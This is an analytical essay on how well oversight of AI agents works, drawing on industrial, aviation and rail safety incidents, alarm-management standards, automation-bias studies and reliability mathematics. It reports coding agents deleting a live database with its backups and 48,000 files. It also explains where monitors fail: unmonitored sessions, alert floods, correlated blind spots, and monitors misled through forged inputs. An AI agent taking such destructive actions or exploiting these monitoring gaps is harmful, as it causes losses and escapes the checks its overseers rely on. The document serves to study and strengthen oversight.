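The reviewer can also misread the absence of an alert. Suppose 1 session in 100 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of the harmful sessions it examines. If a monitored session raises no alert, the chance that it is harmful falls from 1% to about 0.2%. If the monitor never examined the session, the chance is still 1%. Neither session would appear in a list of alerts. The OpenAI research runs that broke into Hugging Face had no chain-of-thought monitoring.

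A gap of this kind contributed to the trouble on Qantas 72. The faulty unit had two halves, one for movement and position and the other for air data. The first half detected its own failure and sent the crew a fault message, but the second sent none before the dives. The crew had no reason to switch off the air data, although doing so was the only action that could have prevented the first dive.

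Airbus soon issued a procedure that told crews to switch off both halves if the first reported a fault. When another Qantas A330 had the same problem in December 2008, its crew turned off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. The procedure needed no new sensor, but it sometimes makes crews switch off a working source of air data.

On the night it crashed, Air France Flight 447 was due to enter airspace controlled from Dakar, where there was no radar coverage of its route over the ocean. The aircraft tried three times to connect to Dakar's automatic position-reporting system, which rejected it because the flight plan was at first missing and then incomplete. The controller entered a plan by hand, and the system displayed a "virtual" flight that followed the planned route.

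BEA reports that at 2:47, 33 minutes after the crash, the Dakar controller gave his colleague in Cape Verde an estimated time for the flight to leave Dakar's airspace. A minute later he added that the crew had not been in contact. At 4:07 the Cape Verde controller asked about the estimate again and pointed out that the time had passed. Controllers were still asking one another about the aircraft after 6:00. An earlier alarm could have started the search sooner, though it could not have saved the people on board.

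The Dakar screen used a triangle for an aircraft connected to the position-reporting system and a square for one whose flight plan the controller had accepted. Flight 447 appeared as a green square, so controllers could see that it was not connected. International rules already required them to follow up when an expected report failed to arrive, but nobody did so in time. An automatic alarm for the missing report would not have depended on a controller noticing it.

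For AI agents, the equivalent remedy is to list every session that should have a monitor and have software compare that list with the scores that arrive. A session without a score then appears as "not monitored" and, after a set time, raises its own alert. The company has to get the list from a source other than the monitor, such as the system that starts the agents or pays for their computing time, because a monitor can't report sessions it has no record of. The company also has to keep the list current, and short-lived sessions and network delays will cause some false alerts.

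## How well do people turn alerts into decisions?

An alert has an effect only if someone notices it, understands it, decides what to do, and has the authority and means to do it. Each of these steps has failed in practice.

| Step | What it needs | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An alert that stands out and lasts | In Zurich in 2002, a collision alarm sounded once and nobody heard it |
| Understand | Facts about what the alert covers | At Three Mile Island, operators mistook a valve's command light for its position |
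| Decide | A standard for acting when unsure | On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to its source and advised against stopping the run |
| Act | Authority and a working control | A controller in Karlsruhe saw two aircraft converging, but Zurich was responsible for them and the phone lines were down |

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but can't prevent it. They also say organisations must explicitly assign the oversight role and train people for it.

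### Milford Haven, July 1994

Too many alerts can overwhelm even people with the training and authority to act on them. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several parts of the plant. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, causing minor injuries to 26 people.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its investigation in 1997. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The operators kept pumping liquid in, and it overflowed into the system that burns off waste gas, where a pipe broke.

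In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out its cause and respond. HSE found that the plant had too many alarms, its designers had prioritised them poorly, and the displays did not help the operators understand what was happening. Engineers call such a burst an alarm flood. It can occur even when every alarm is correct, because one fault upsets many measurements at once.

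### Washington, June 2009

Even when alarms arrive slowly enough to read, they can be useless if people have learned to ignore them. On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train, killing nine people. The railway detected trains with track circuits, which use electrical signals in the rails. The circuit under the stopped train failed to detect it, so the automatic control system signalled the following train to proceed at full speed.

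The same circuit had been failing since maintenance work five days earlier. According to the NTSB's 2010 report, earlier trains had coasted through the faulty section, but this one stopped entirely inside it. The control centre's software raised an alarm when a circuit appeared to lose a train, but it raised roughly 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, about one every 76 seconds, and staff routinely ignored them.

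Ignoring these alarms was a reasonable habit for a controller, since nearly all earlier ones had led to nothing. Managers had more power to fix the problem, because they could have the circuits repaired or the alarm rule changed. After two near-collisions in 2005, Metro's engineers had developed a better test for such faults, but the technicians who worked on the circuit in 2009 did not know about it.

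### How many alarms can one person handle?

EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, two widely used guides, give limits for the number of alarms per operator. The first comes from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, and the second from the International Society of Automation.

| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 (2016 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, very likely acceptable | Fewer than 1 alarm in 10 minutes | About 6 an hour, or 150 a day |
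| Normal operation, still manageable | 1 in 5 minutes | About 12 an hour, or 300 a day |
| After an upset | Under 10 in 10 minutes should be manageable; over 100 is excessive | A flood starts at 10 in 10 minutes |

At Milford Haven, there were 250 alarms in 10 minutes, or 125 for each operator. EEMUA 191 says that above 100 alarms in 10 minutes, operators will very probably stop using the alarm system.

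Under ISA-18.2, a signal counts as an alarm only if it needs a timely response from the operator. Everything else belongs in a log or on a display. Both guides also suggest giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because a priority label carries little information if most alarms are marked high.

These limits are probably too high for people who review AI agents. A plant operator may answer an alarm by adjusting a valve, but a reviewer may need ten minutes to read a session. At that pace, six alerts an hour would take up all of the reviewer's time, and 40 open alerts would take almost seven hours to clear.

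Software can reduce reviewers' load by grouping alerts with a common cause. For example, if 700 agents use the same message board, the reviewer needs only one alert about the board and a count of the agents. But grouping can also hide an agent that is behaving differently from the others, so the software should keep alerts about any agent that starts a new kind of behaviour out of the group.

### Automation bias

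Companies also reduce the workload by having a model summarise each alert and recommend a response. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It leads people to follow wrong advice and miss problems the system did not point out.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Half of the doctors were offered sound advice on every case, and the other half were offered advice with errors planted in three of the six. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Scores fell even though the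 doctors had been trained and knew that AI makes mistakes. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved the experts' performance overall, but the researchers also measured a 7% rate of automation bias, in which an expert gave up a correct initial estimate for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

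In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) asked people to look for errors in the record of steps taken by an agent that operates a computer. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that asked its reviewers whether they liked the new display could easily conclude that oversight had improved.

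The two medical studies are small, and diagnosing a patient differs from deciding whether to stop an agent. Planting errors in half of the cases also made errors far more common than real misbehaviour is. The results could therefore be too pessimistic, because reviewers would see less bad advice in practice, or too optimistic, because people who rarely meet an error tend to stop looking for one. People rarely refused the dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's test, which suggests that excessive optimism is the greater concern.

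One remedy is to show the reviewer the evidence first and the model's recommendation only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement. This takes longer, and the experts in Rosbach's study sometimes still abandoned a correct first estimate. But the company would at least have a record of how often reviewers changed their judgement after seeing the recommendation, and whether the change was for the better.

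### Tumbler Ridge: from a company to the police

Sometimes reviewers cannot stop the danger they find and have to report it to another organisation. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. Six of the victims were pupils or staff at the local secondary school, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

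O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who banned it for breaking the rules. They did not refer it to the police because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required. CP24 (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the account's posts included scenarios of gun violence and had alarmed staff.

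Detection and delivery inside OpenAI therefore worked, and the ban was an act of enforcement. But it applied to only one account, and the person who posed the danger used a second, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. The company discovered the second account only after her name became public.

OpenAI also seems to have been poorly prepared to contact the police. According to the British Columbia government, OpenAI met with provincial officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the account. SeekYourSounds reports that, according to the province, OpenAI asked for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) a day later. Although such details are quick to find, a company should have them before it needs them urgently.

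The threshold was the main obstacle. "Imminent" is a sensible condition for sending officers to someone's door within the hour, but a poor one to apply to every kind of referral, because an attack that is eight months away can't meet it, however serious the person is.

OpenAI has since loosened the criteria. O'Leary says they now cover users who pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of its automated thresholds.

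O'Leary dates the work with experts on the criteria to "several months" before the 26 February letter, so at least part of the revision seems to have begun before the shooting. When a company lowers a threshold, cases it previously closed may now qualify, and someone has to review them again. Canada's AI minister said in March that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had agreed to such a review. The company's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

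### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. Whether this is true depends on what the police could lawfully have done with the posts in June 2025 and what else they knew.

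Several official inquiries may help answer this. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting that will examine the role of AI, how the attacker got the weapons, and access to mental health services, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Canada's AI safety institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols in April and was preparing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

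British Columbia's privacy commissioner is separately investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its replies could influence behaviour. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the commissioner's order for documents.

The shooter's ChatGPT conversations matter most for judging the reviewers, and OpenAI has lost a bid to keep them secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises a November account in the magazine Mother Jones of exchanges about guns in the months before the attack. If some of those exchanges came after the ban, OpenAI's monitoring missed a second chance to alert someone.

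### The case for a high threshold

A lower threshold would also send the police to harmless people. Attackers are so rare among hundreds of millions of users that harmless people would make up most of those reported. They might be writing fiction, or be angry or ill. OpenAI has cited the distress of an unexpected police visit as a reason to avoid over-enforcement.

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects stricter reporting to wrongly flag more users, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). He points to systems that automatically report child abuse images and have flagged parents who photographed a child in the bath. He also cites no-fly lists, from which innocent people have struggled to remove their names.

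Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that if chatbot companies must report suspicious conversations, the same duty would presumably extend to email, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write. Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalation and how many reports they make each year. If those standards turned out to be too strict, the government could set uniform ones.

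This is a strong argument against a low threshold, and publishing the numbers would let outsiders see the downsides of a given threshold. Geist is less persuasive in arguing that a company should be judged by whether it followed its own process. OpenAI may have followed its process exactly in June 2025, but that process had no step between banning an account and calling the police. A trained specialist, inside or outside the company, could have assessed the case further before anyone involved the police. Adding this step would expose fewer people to police visits than lowering the threshold for direct referral, though the specialist would still read private conversations.

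### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written human oversight of AI into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Their developers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system and its risks, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
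- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

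These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

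The article covers all four steps from noticing to acting, and it is unusual in naming automation bias. But it sets no limit on alerts per person, no response time and no minimum detection rate. A company could give every reviewer a stop button and training on automation bias and still send them 40 alerts an hour. Knowing about the bias may also do little to prevent it, judging by the trained doctors in Qazi's experiment. The rule that two people must confirm a match is more concrete, though it adds less protection if both rely on the same misleading score.

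### When should software act without waiting for a person?

Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being right. If it is right, acting at once instead of waiting for a person prevents harm *H*. If it is wrong, acting at once costs *C*. Immediate action has the lower expected cost when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

Suppose that freezing the coding agent by mistake costs €50 in delayed work, and that a harmful agent would do €10,000 of damage while the reviewer opened the alert. Software should then freeze the agent whenever the alert has more than about a 0.5% chance of being right. If the automatic response instead deleted the agent's unfinished work, at a cost of €5,000, the alert would need a 33% chance of being right. Mild, reversible actions can therefore be justified by much weaker evidence.

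*H* captures the effect of the time available. If the reviewer could respond instantly, waiting would cause no harm and automatic action would have no advantage. But if the reviewer needs 30 minutes and the agent can copy a database in ten seconds, almost all of the harm happens before the reviewer responds.

| Action | Time available | Can someone undo it? | Cost of a false alarm | Sensible choice |
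|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip a reactor | Seconds | Yes, by restarting | Lost electricity | Automatic |
| Freeze a coding agent between steps | Seconds | Yes | Delayed work | Automatic, with a person deciding on the restart |
| Stop an agent while it moves a database | Seconds to minutes | Partly | Incomplete data | Automatic return to a prepared safe point, then a person |
| Ban a user | Hours to days | Partly, on appeal | Lost access | Block messages automatically, and let a person decide on the ban |
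| Report a user to the police | Minutes to months | No | A police visit, lasting suspicion | A person, with a fast route for emergencies |

The figures in the formula will often be guesses, and an uncalibrated score can't be used as *p*. The formula also treats each alert separately, although false alarms do more harm the more often they occur. If software freezes agents 50 times a day for no good reason, the people releasing them will start doing so without reading the record, as Metro's controllers did with their alarms. Before automating a freeze, a company should estimate how many agents it will have to release each day and make sure enough people have time to examine each one.

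## How reliable and how fast is the whole chain?

Manheim and Homewood estimate how much harm an oversight system prevents by multiplying three success rates. Splitting the work into five steps shows more clearly where cases are lost. The rates below are invented.

| Step | Success rate | Left of 1,000 harmful acts | Whole chain if this step were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers the act | 95% | 950 | 64% |
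| The monitor detects it | 90% | 855 | 68% |
| A rule, model or person interprets the reading correctly | 80% | 684 | 76% |
| The decision arrives in time | 90% | 616 | 68% |
| The stop works | 99% | 609 | 62% |

The chain stops 61% of harmful acts, although every step succeeds at least 80% of the time. Interpretation is the weakest step and offers the most room for improvement. Halving its errors would raise the total to 69%, while a stop switch that never failed would add less than one percentage point. The company still has to compare costs, since a better monitor may be cheaper than more skilled reviewers.

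Each rate must again refer to the cases that passed the earlier steps. If a monitor detects only blatant misbehaviour, its reviewers see only easy cases, so they may interpret 95% of its alerts correctly and still do badly on subtle ones. If the company had instead measured all five rates separately on all harmful acts, it would know only that the chain stops between 54% and 80% of them. The lower limit is 54% because the failure rates add up to 46%, and the upper limit is 80% because the weakest step handles only that share.

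*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives illustrative figures for a similar case, a care robot. Its three safety layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. Together they are at least 77% reliable however their failures overlap, and 79% reliable if the failures are independent. If the later layers do better on cases that the earlier ones have filtered, the figure is 86%.

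### Ninety true alerts among ten thousand

Harmful sessions are rare, so even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm its reviewers with false alerts. Suppose a company runs 10 million sessions a month, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is true.

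Reading every alert at ten minutes each takes 1,682 hours, a month's work for 12 people who each read for 140 hours. They would spend almost 19 hours reading for every harmful session they found.

A second check can remove most of this work. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 5% of the false ones.

| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
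| First check alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,682 |
| With a second check that keeps 5% of false alerts | 81 | 500 | 14% | 97 |
| With a second check that keeps 50% of false alerts | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 847 |
| First check alone, false-alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 182 |

The second check loses nine harmful sessions, which lowers the success rate of the whole chain from 61% to 55%. The tradeoff is worthwhile if the company has two reviewers instead of 12, because two people could not have read all the original alerts.

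A second check saves much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models as graders. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and a cascade with another decision model brought only small gains.

OpenAI's March monitor raised alerts far less often than the one in this example, at most once in 20,000 sessions. IT Brief UK reports that many of the monitor's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts came from deliberate internal tests. Reading 1,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, which is manageable over five months.

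### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants use two international standards to calculate how likely the equipment is to fail when needed. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) presents IEC 61511 as the application of IEC 61508 to the process industry. The central measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), where a demand is an occasion when the plant needs the protection.

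The main concern is a dangerous undetected failure, in which a component can no longer act and nobody knows. For example, a shutdown valve that has rusted open can go unnoticed until somebody tests it or an emergency requires it to close.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the usual formulas. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ the time between tests. At *t* hours after a test, the chance that the component has already failed is about λ*t*. This grows steadily from zero to λτ, so its average is:

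PFDavg = λτ ÷ 2

If a component fails twice per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), λτ is 0.0175 and PFDavg is 0.0088. The component would fail to respond to about 1 demand in 114, and would be out of action without anyone knowing for an average of 77 hours a year.

Now suppose the plant has two such channels and either can shut it down. The protection fails only if both have failed, which at time *t* has a probability of about (λ*t*)². The average of *t*² over the interval is τ² ÷ 3, so:

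PFDavg = (λτ)² ÷ 3 = 0.00010

The pair would fail on about 1 demand in 9,800, which makes it 86 times as reliable as one channel. These formulas assume that the channels are identical and fail independently, that technicians test both at the same time, and that each test leaves them as good as new.

Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the failure probability of a complete safety function by adding the failure probabilities of the sensor, the logic and the final element. Adding is a good approximation to multiplying success rates when all the failure probabilities are tiny. For the AI chain above, it would give a failure rate of 46%, but the correct rate is 39%.

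### A 10% common cause

Two identical valves may rust for the same reason, or the same technician may install both badly. Engineers usually account for such shared failures with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures affects every channel at once. They add these failures to the calculation as if they came from one extra component that the whole system depends on.

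With β at 10%, the independent part of the pair's PFDavg is (0.9 × 0.0175)² ÷ 3 = 0.00008. The common-cause part is 0.1 × 0.0175 ÷ 2 = 0.00088, so the total is 0.00096. Shared failures make up only a tenth of each channel's failures, but they account for 91% of the pair's PFDavg. Because of them, the pair is nine times as reliable as one channel instead of 86 times.

| Change to the pair | PFDavg |
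|---|---|
| None | 0.00096 |
| Add a third identical channel | 0.00088 |
| Halve the common-cause share to 5% | 0.00053 |
| Test every six months | 0.00046 |

The third channel adds very little because it shares the same weakness. If the plant needed a PFDavg of 0.0005, adding channels would never be enough, because the common-cause part alone exceeds that. *SAGE* (2026) states the same limit for layers of AI safeguards. Once the common-cause share exceeds the target, improving individual layers cannot meet it. The designer has to reduce the shared cause, for example by using different vendors, training data or kinds of input.

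### The price in spurious trips

If either channel can shut the plant down, either can also do so by mistake. Suppose each channel sends a false trip signal 5 times per million hours, and 10% of these signals also have a common cause. The table uses the same dangerous failure rate and yearly tests as before.

| Arrangement | Fails on demand | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.88% | 23 years |
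| Two channels, either can trip | 0.10% | 12 years |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.7% | about 230 years |
| Three channels, any two can trip | 0.11% | about 230 years |

Requiring both channels to agree nearly eliminates spurious trips but makes the protection less reliable than a single channel. A vote of two out of three, like the reactor's two out of four, does well on both measures but needs a third channel. The long intervals in the table depend on staff noticing and repairing a channel that signals falsely, even when the vote prevents a trip. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* bases its formulas on the same assumption.

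AI monitors that approve actions involve a similar choice. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested twelve small monitors that approved or refused invented payments while an attacker tried to mislead them. In a pilot, requiring all twelve to approve blocked 98.5% of correct payments. Many of those payments came with text designed to get them refused, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use. But an attacker who wants to disrupt a business could produce such text, and under this rule would need to mislead only one monitor to block a payment.

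### Do AI monitors miss the same cases?

Long before anyone used AI monitors, software teams had different people write the same program in the hope that the versions would fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by different people from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also describes a newer study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which language models wrote the programs. A majority vote among five of these programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently.

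Language models also share errors when they judge other models' work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this especially among accurate models and among those with the same developer or basic architecture. Stronger monitors may therefore not be more independent.

More recent measurements support it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with trusted answers. The average correlation between the errors of ten judges was 0.21, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that two judges always err together. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

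*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which nine judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes.

Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two judges each err on 8% of cases with that correlation, then when one errs, there is a roughly 60% chance that the other does too. That is a β of about 60%, which would alarm an engineer who had allowed for 10%.

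Hard cases can make even unrelated judges fail together. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38 items in one language-reasoning test, 8 in another and 4 in a third. If their errors were independent, we would expect far fewer than one such item. The humans may have been wrong about some of these items, and difficulty may explain others. But a session that all of a company's monitors miss does the same damage whatever the reason.

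Weak monitors disagree partly because they make different mistakes, so choosing monitors for their disagreement doesn't solve the problem. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 code monitors and found no detectable benefit from combining different model families. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding five weaker models to six strong ones, but on one dataset the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for three models from different companies alone.

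A simple model shows how much shared blind spots matter. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) supposes that a fraction of cases affects all the checkers alike, and that they err independently on the rest. If each of three monitors misses 10% of harmful cases and the shared fraction is 20%, all three miss:

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 2.1%

With full independence they would miss 0.1%. Even a hundred monitors would still miss 2%.

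In Zanolini's experiment, giving monitors different evidence worked better than using different models. Each of four models ran as three separate monitors, one reading an invoice email, one the company's own supplier record and one the supplier's website. When an attacker falsified one source, the monitors that read it could approve a fraud, but those reading the other two almost never did. Three much stronger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google behaved the same way. If all three had been asked about one forged invoice, they would all have wrongly approved it.

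Zanolini therefore proposes approving a payment only if the monitors in favour have read at least two different sources. In a second experiment, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule. Both let through 0.1% of frauds. Under one attack, only monitors of a single source approved a correct payment, so the rule blocked it. Adding a fixed program that compares the payment with the supplier record solved this.

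This is good evidence for payments, where a company can check the same fact in several places. It is weaker for a coding agent, because there may be no second record of what the user meant or why the agent opened a file.

### The time condition

Even a perfect judgement is useless if it arrives late. For the system to prevent harm:

detection + queueing + decision + stopping < time to harm

Process engineers call the right-hand side the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, following IEC 61508, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act. The protection usually has less time, because it starts only when a reading crosses its limit. The refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* counts the available response time from that moment.

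Suppose the cooling of a chemical vessel fails at 120 °C and the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. The trip limit is 150 °C and the vessel is safe up to 170 °C. The process safety time, which is how long the vessel takes to reach 170 °C, is 25 minutes, but 15 of these pass before the trip, which leaves ten. The sensor lags by 30 seconds, the logic takes less than a second, and the valve needs 20 seconds to cut off the feed. The vessel then keeps heating for three minutes. The total is about four minutes, which is less than the ten available, so the vessel stays safe.

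That margin can shrink as equipment ages. Dearden, in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, warns that parts such as valves on fouled pipes may become slower, and says the design should allow for this. If the valve took two minutes, the total would be five and a half minutes. *Interlock System Response Time*, a forum page on Instrumentation Tools, gives a rule of thumb that the response should finish within half the allotted time, which here is five minutes. The slower valve would therefore need attention even though it still acted in time.

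With the alarm set at 150 °C, an operator who took ten minutes to decide would be too late. Setting it at 140 °C would leave 15 minutes, of which the operator and equipment would use almost 14, but the lower limit would cause more false alarms.

An AI agent can cause harm within seconds. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, this took nine seconds and a single call to its cloud provider. The table compares that time with a human reviewer's. For the reviewer, it uses invented times for detection, queueing and decision, plus the 35 seconds that OpenAI's Control Room needs to halt a model.

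| | Chemical vessel, automatic trip | Coding agent, human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Queueing | None | 10 minutes |
| Decision | Under 1 second | 10 minutes |
| Stopping | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Total | About 4 minutes | About 21 minutes |
| Time to harm | 10 minutes | 9 seconds |

The company could close this gap by holding the call before it runs, as FORGE does, or by lengthening the time to harm. Hiring faster reviewers would not close it, and neither would OpenAI's 30-minute rules. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the provider asked for no confirmation and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Losing that volume therefore meant losing both. If the provider had kept deleted data recoverable for a week, a person would have had days to notice the mistake.

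Stopping late is still worthwhile when harm builds up gradually. An agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. If it deleted them at a steady rate, stopping it after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of them.

### Queues and late detection

Of the four times in the condition, queueing time varies most from day to day because it depends on everyone else's alerts. Suppose one reviewer takes ten minutes per alert on average, and harm occurs 30 minutes after an alert. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary randomly, standard queueing formulas give the results below. In the last column, the rate from the column before it replaces the chain's 90% for a timely decision.

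| Alerts per hour | Average wait before the reviewer starts | Decided within 30 minutes | Harmful acts stopped by the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 minutes | 78% | 53% |
| 4 | 20 minutes | 63% | 43% |
| 5 | 50 minutes | 39% | 27% |

Two extra false alarms an hour would halve the number of harmful acts stopped, even though the monitor would detect just as many. The reviewer would still be idle a sixth of the time at five alerts an hour, so a manager looking only at workload might see nothing wrong. Reading the most dangerous alerts first helps, as long as the scores identify them correctly.

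Security engineers at nuclear sites combine the chain and the time condition in one calculation. Sandia National Laboratories (2005), an American weapons laboratory, explains that detecting an intruder requires a working sensor and an alarm that reaches the central station. The laboratory's *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* describes EASI, its method for estimating the chance that guards arrive before the intruder finishes. Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, writes the formula as a sum over the barriers the intruder crosses. The term for each barrier is the chance that it is the first to detect the intruder, multiplied by the chances that the message arrives and that the guards come in time.

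The same calculation applies to an agent that needs three tool calls to steal a database. Suppose the monitor has a 50% chance of detecting each call, and 90% of its alerts reach the reviewer. The reviewer stops the theft in 90% of cases after an alert on the first call, 50% after the second and 10% after the third.

| Call first detected | Calculation | Chance of stopping the theft |
|---|---|---|
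| 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 1.1% |
| **Total** | | **about 53%** |

The monitor detects 87.5% of thefts at some point, but the system stops only 53%. To stop more, a company should make its monitor better at recognising the first call of a theft, because detection at the end rarely leaves time to act.

### Why hardware failure rates do not transfer

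A valve wears out at a rate that engineers can measure on thousands of similar valves, and a yearly test followed by a repair makes it reliable again. Testing it twice as often halves its PFDavg. An AI monitor, however, may misjudge a certain kind of session every time, from its first day, even when nothing has malfunctioned. More frequent testing won't reduce these misses unless someone retrains the monitor or adds another check.

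This difference applies to software generally. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that PFDavg mainly suits hardware, which is tested and repaired. The paper treats software as having a fixed chance of failing each time it is needed. Safety standards also handle the two differently. They set a target called a safety integrity level, which limits the probability of failure on demand. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), engineers use measurements of random failures to show that hardware meets the target, but rely on increasingly rigorous development methods for software.

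Even a fixed chance of failure per demand is too simple a model for an AI monitor. If 700 agents use the same trick, a monitor that misses one will probably miss the others, so they don't count as 700 independent tests. The miss rate also changes with the mix of tasks and the version of the agent, and an attacker can raise it by looking for cases that the monitor misses.

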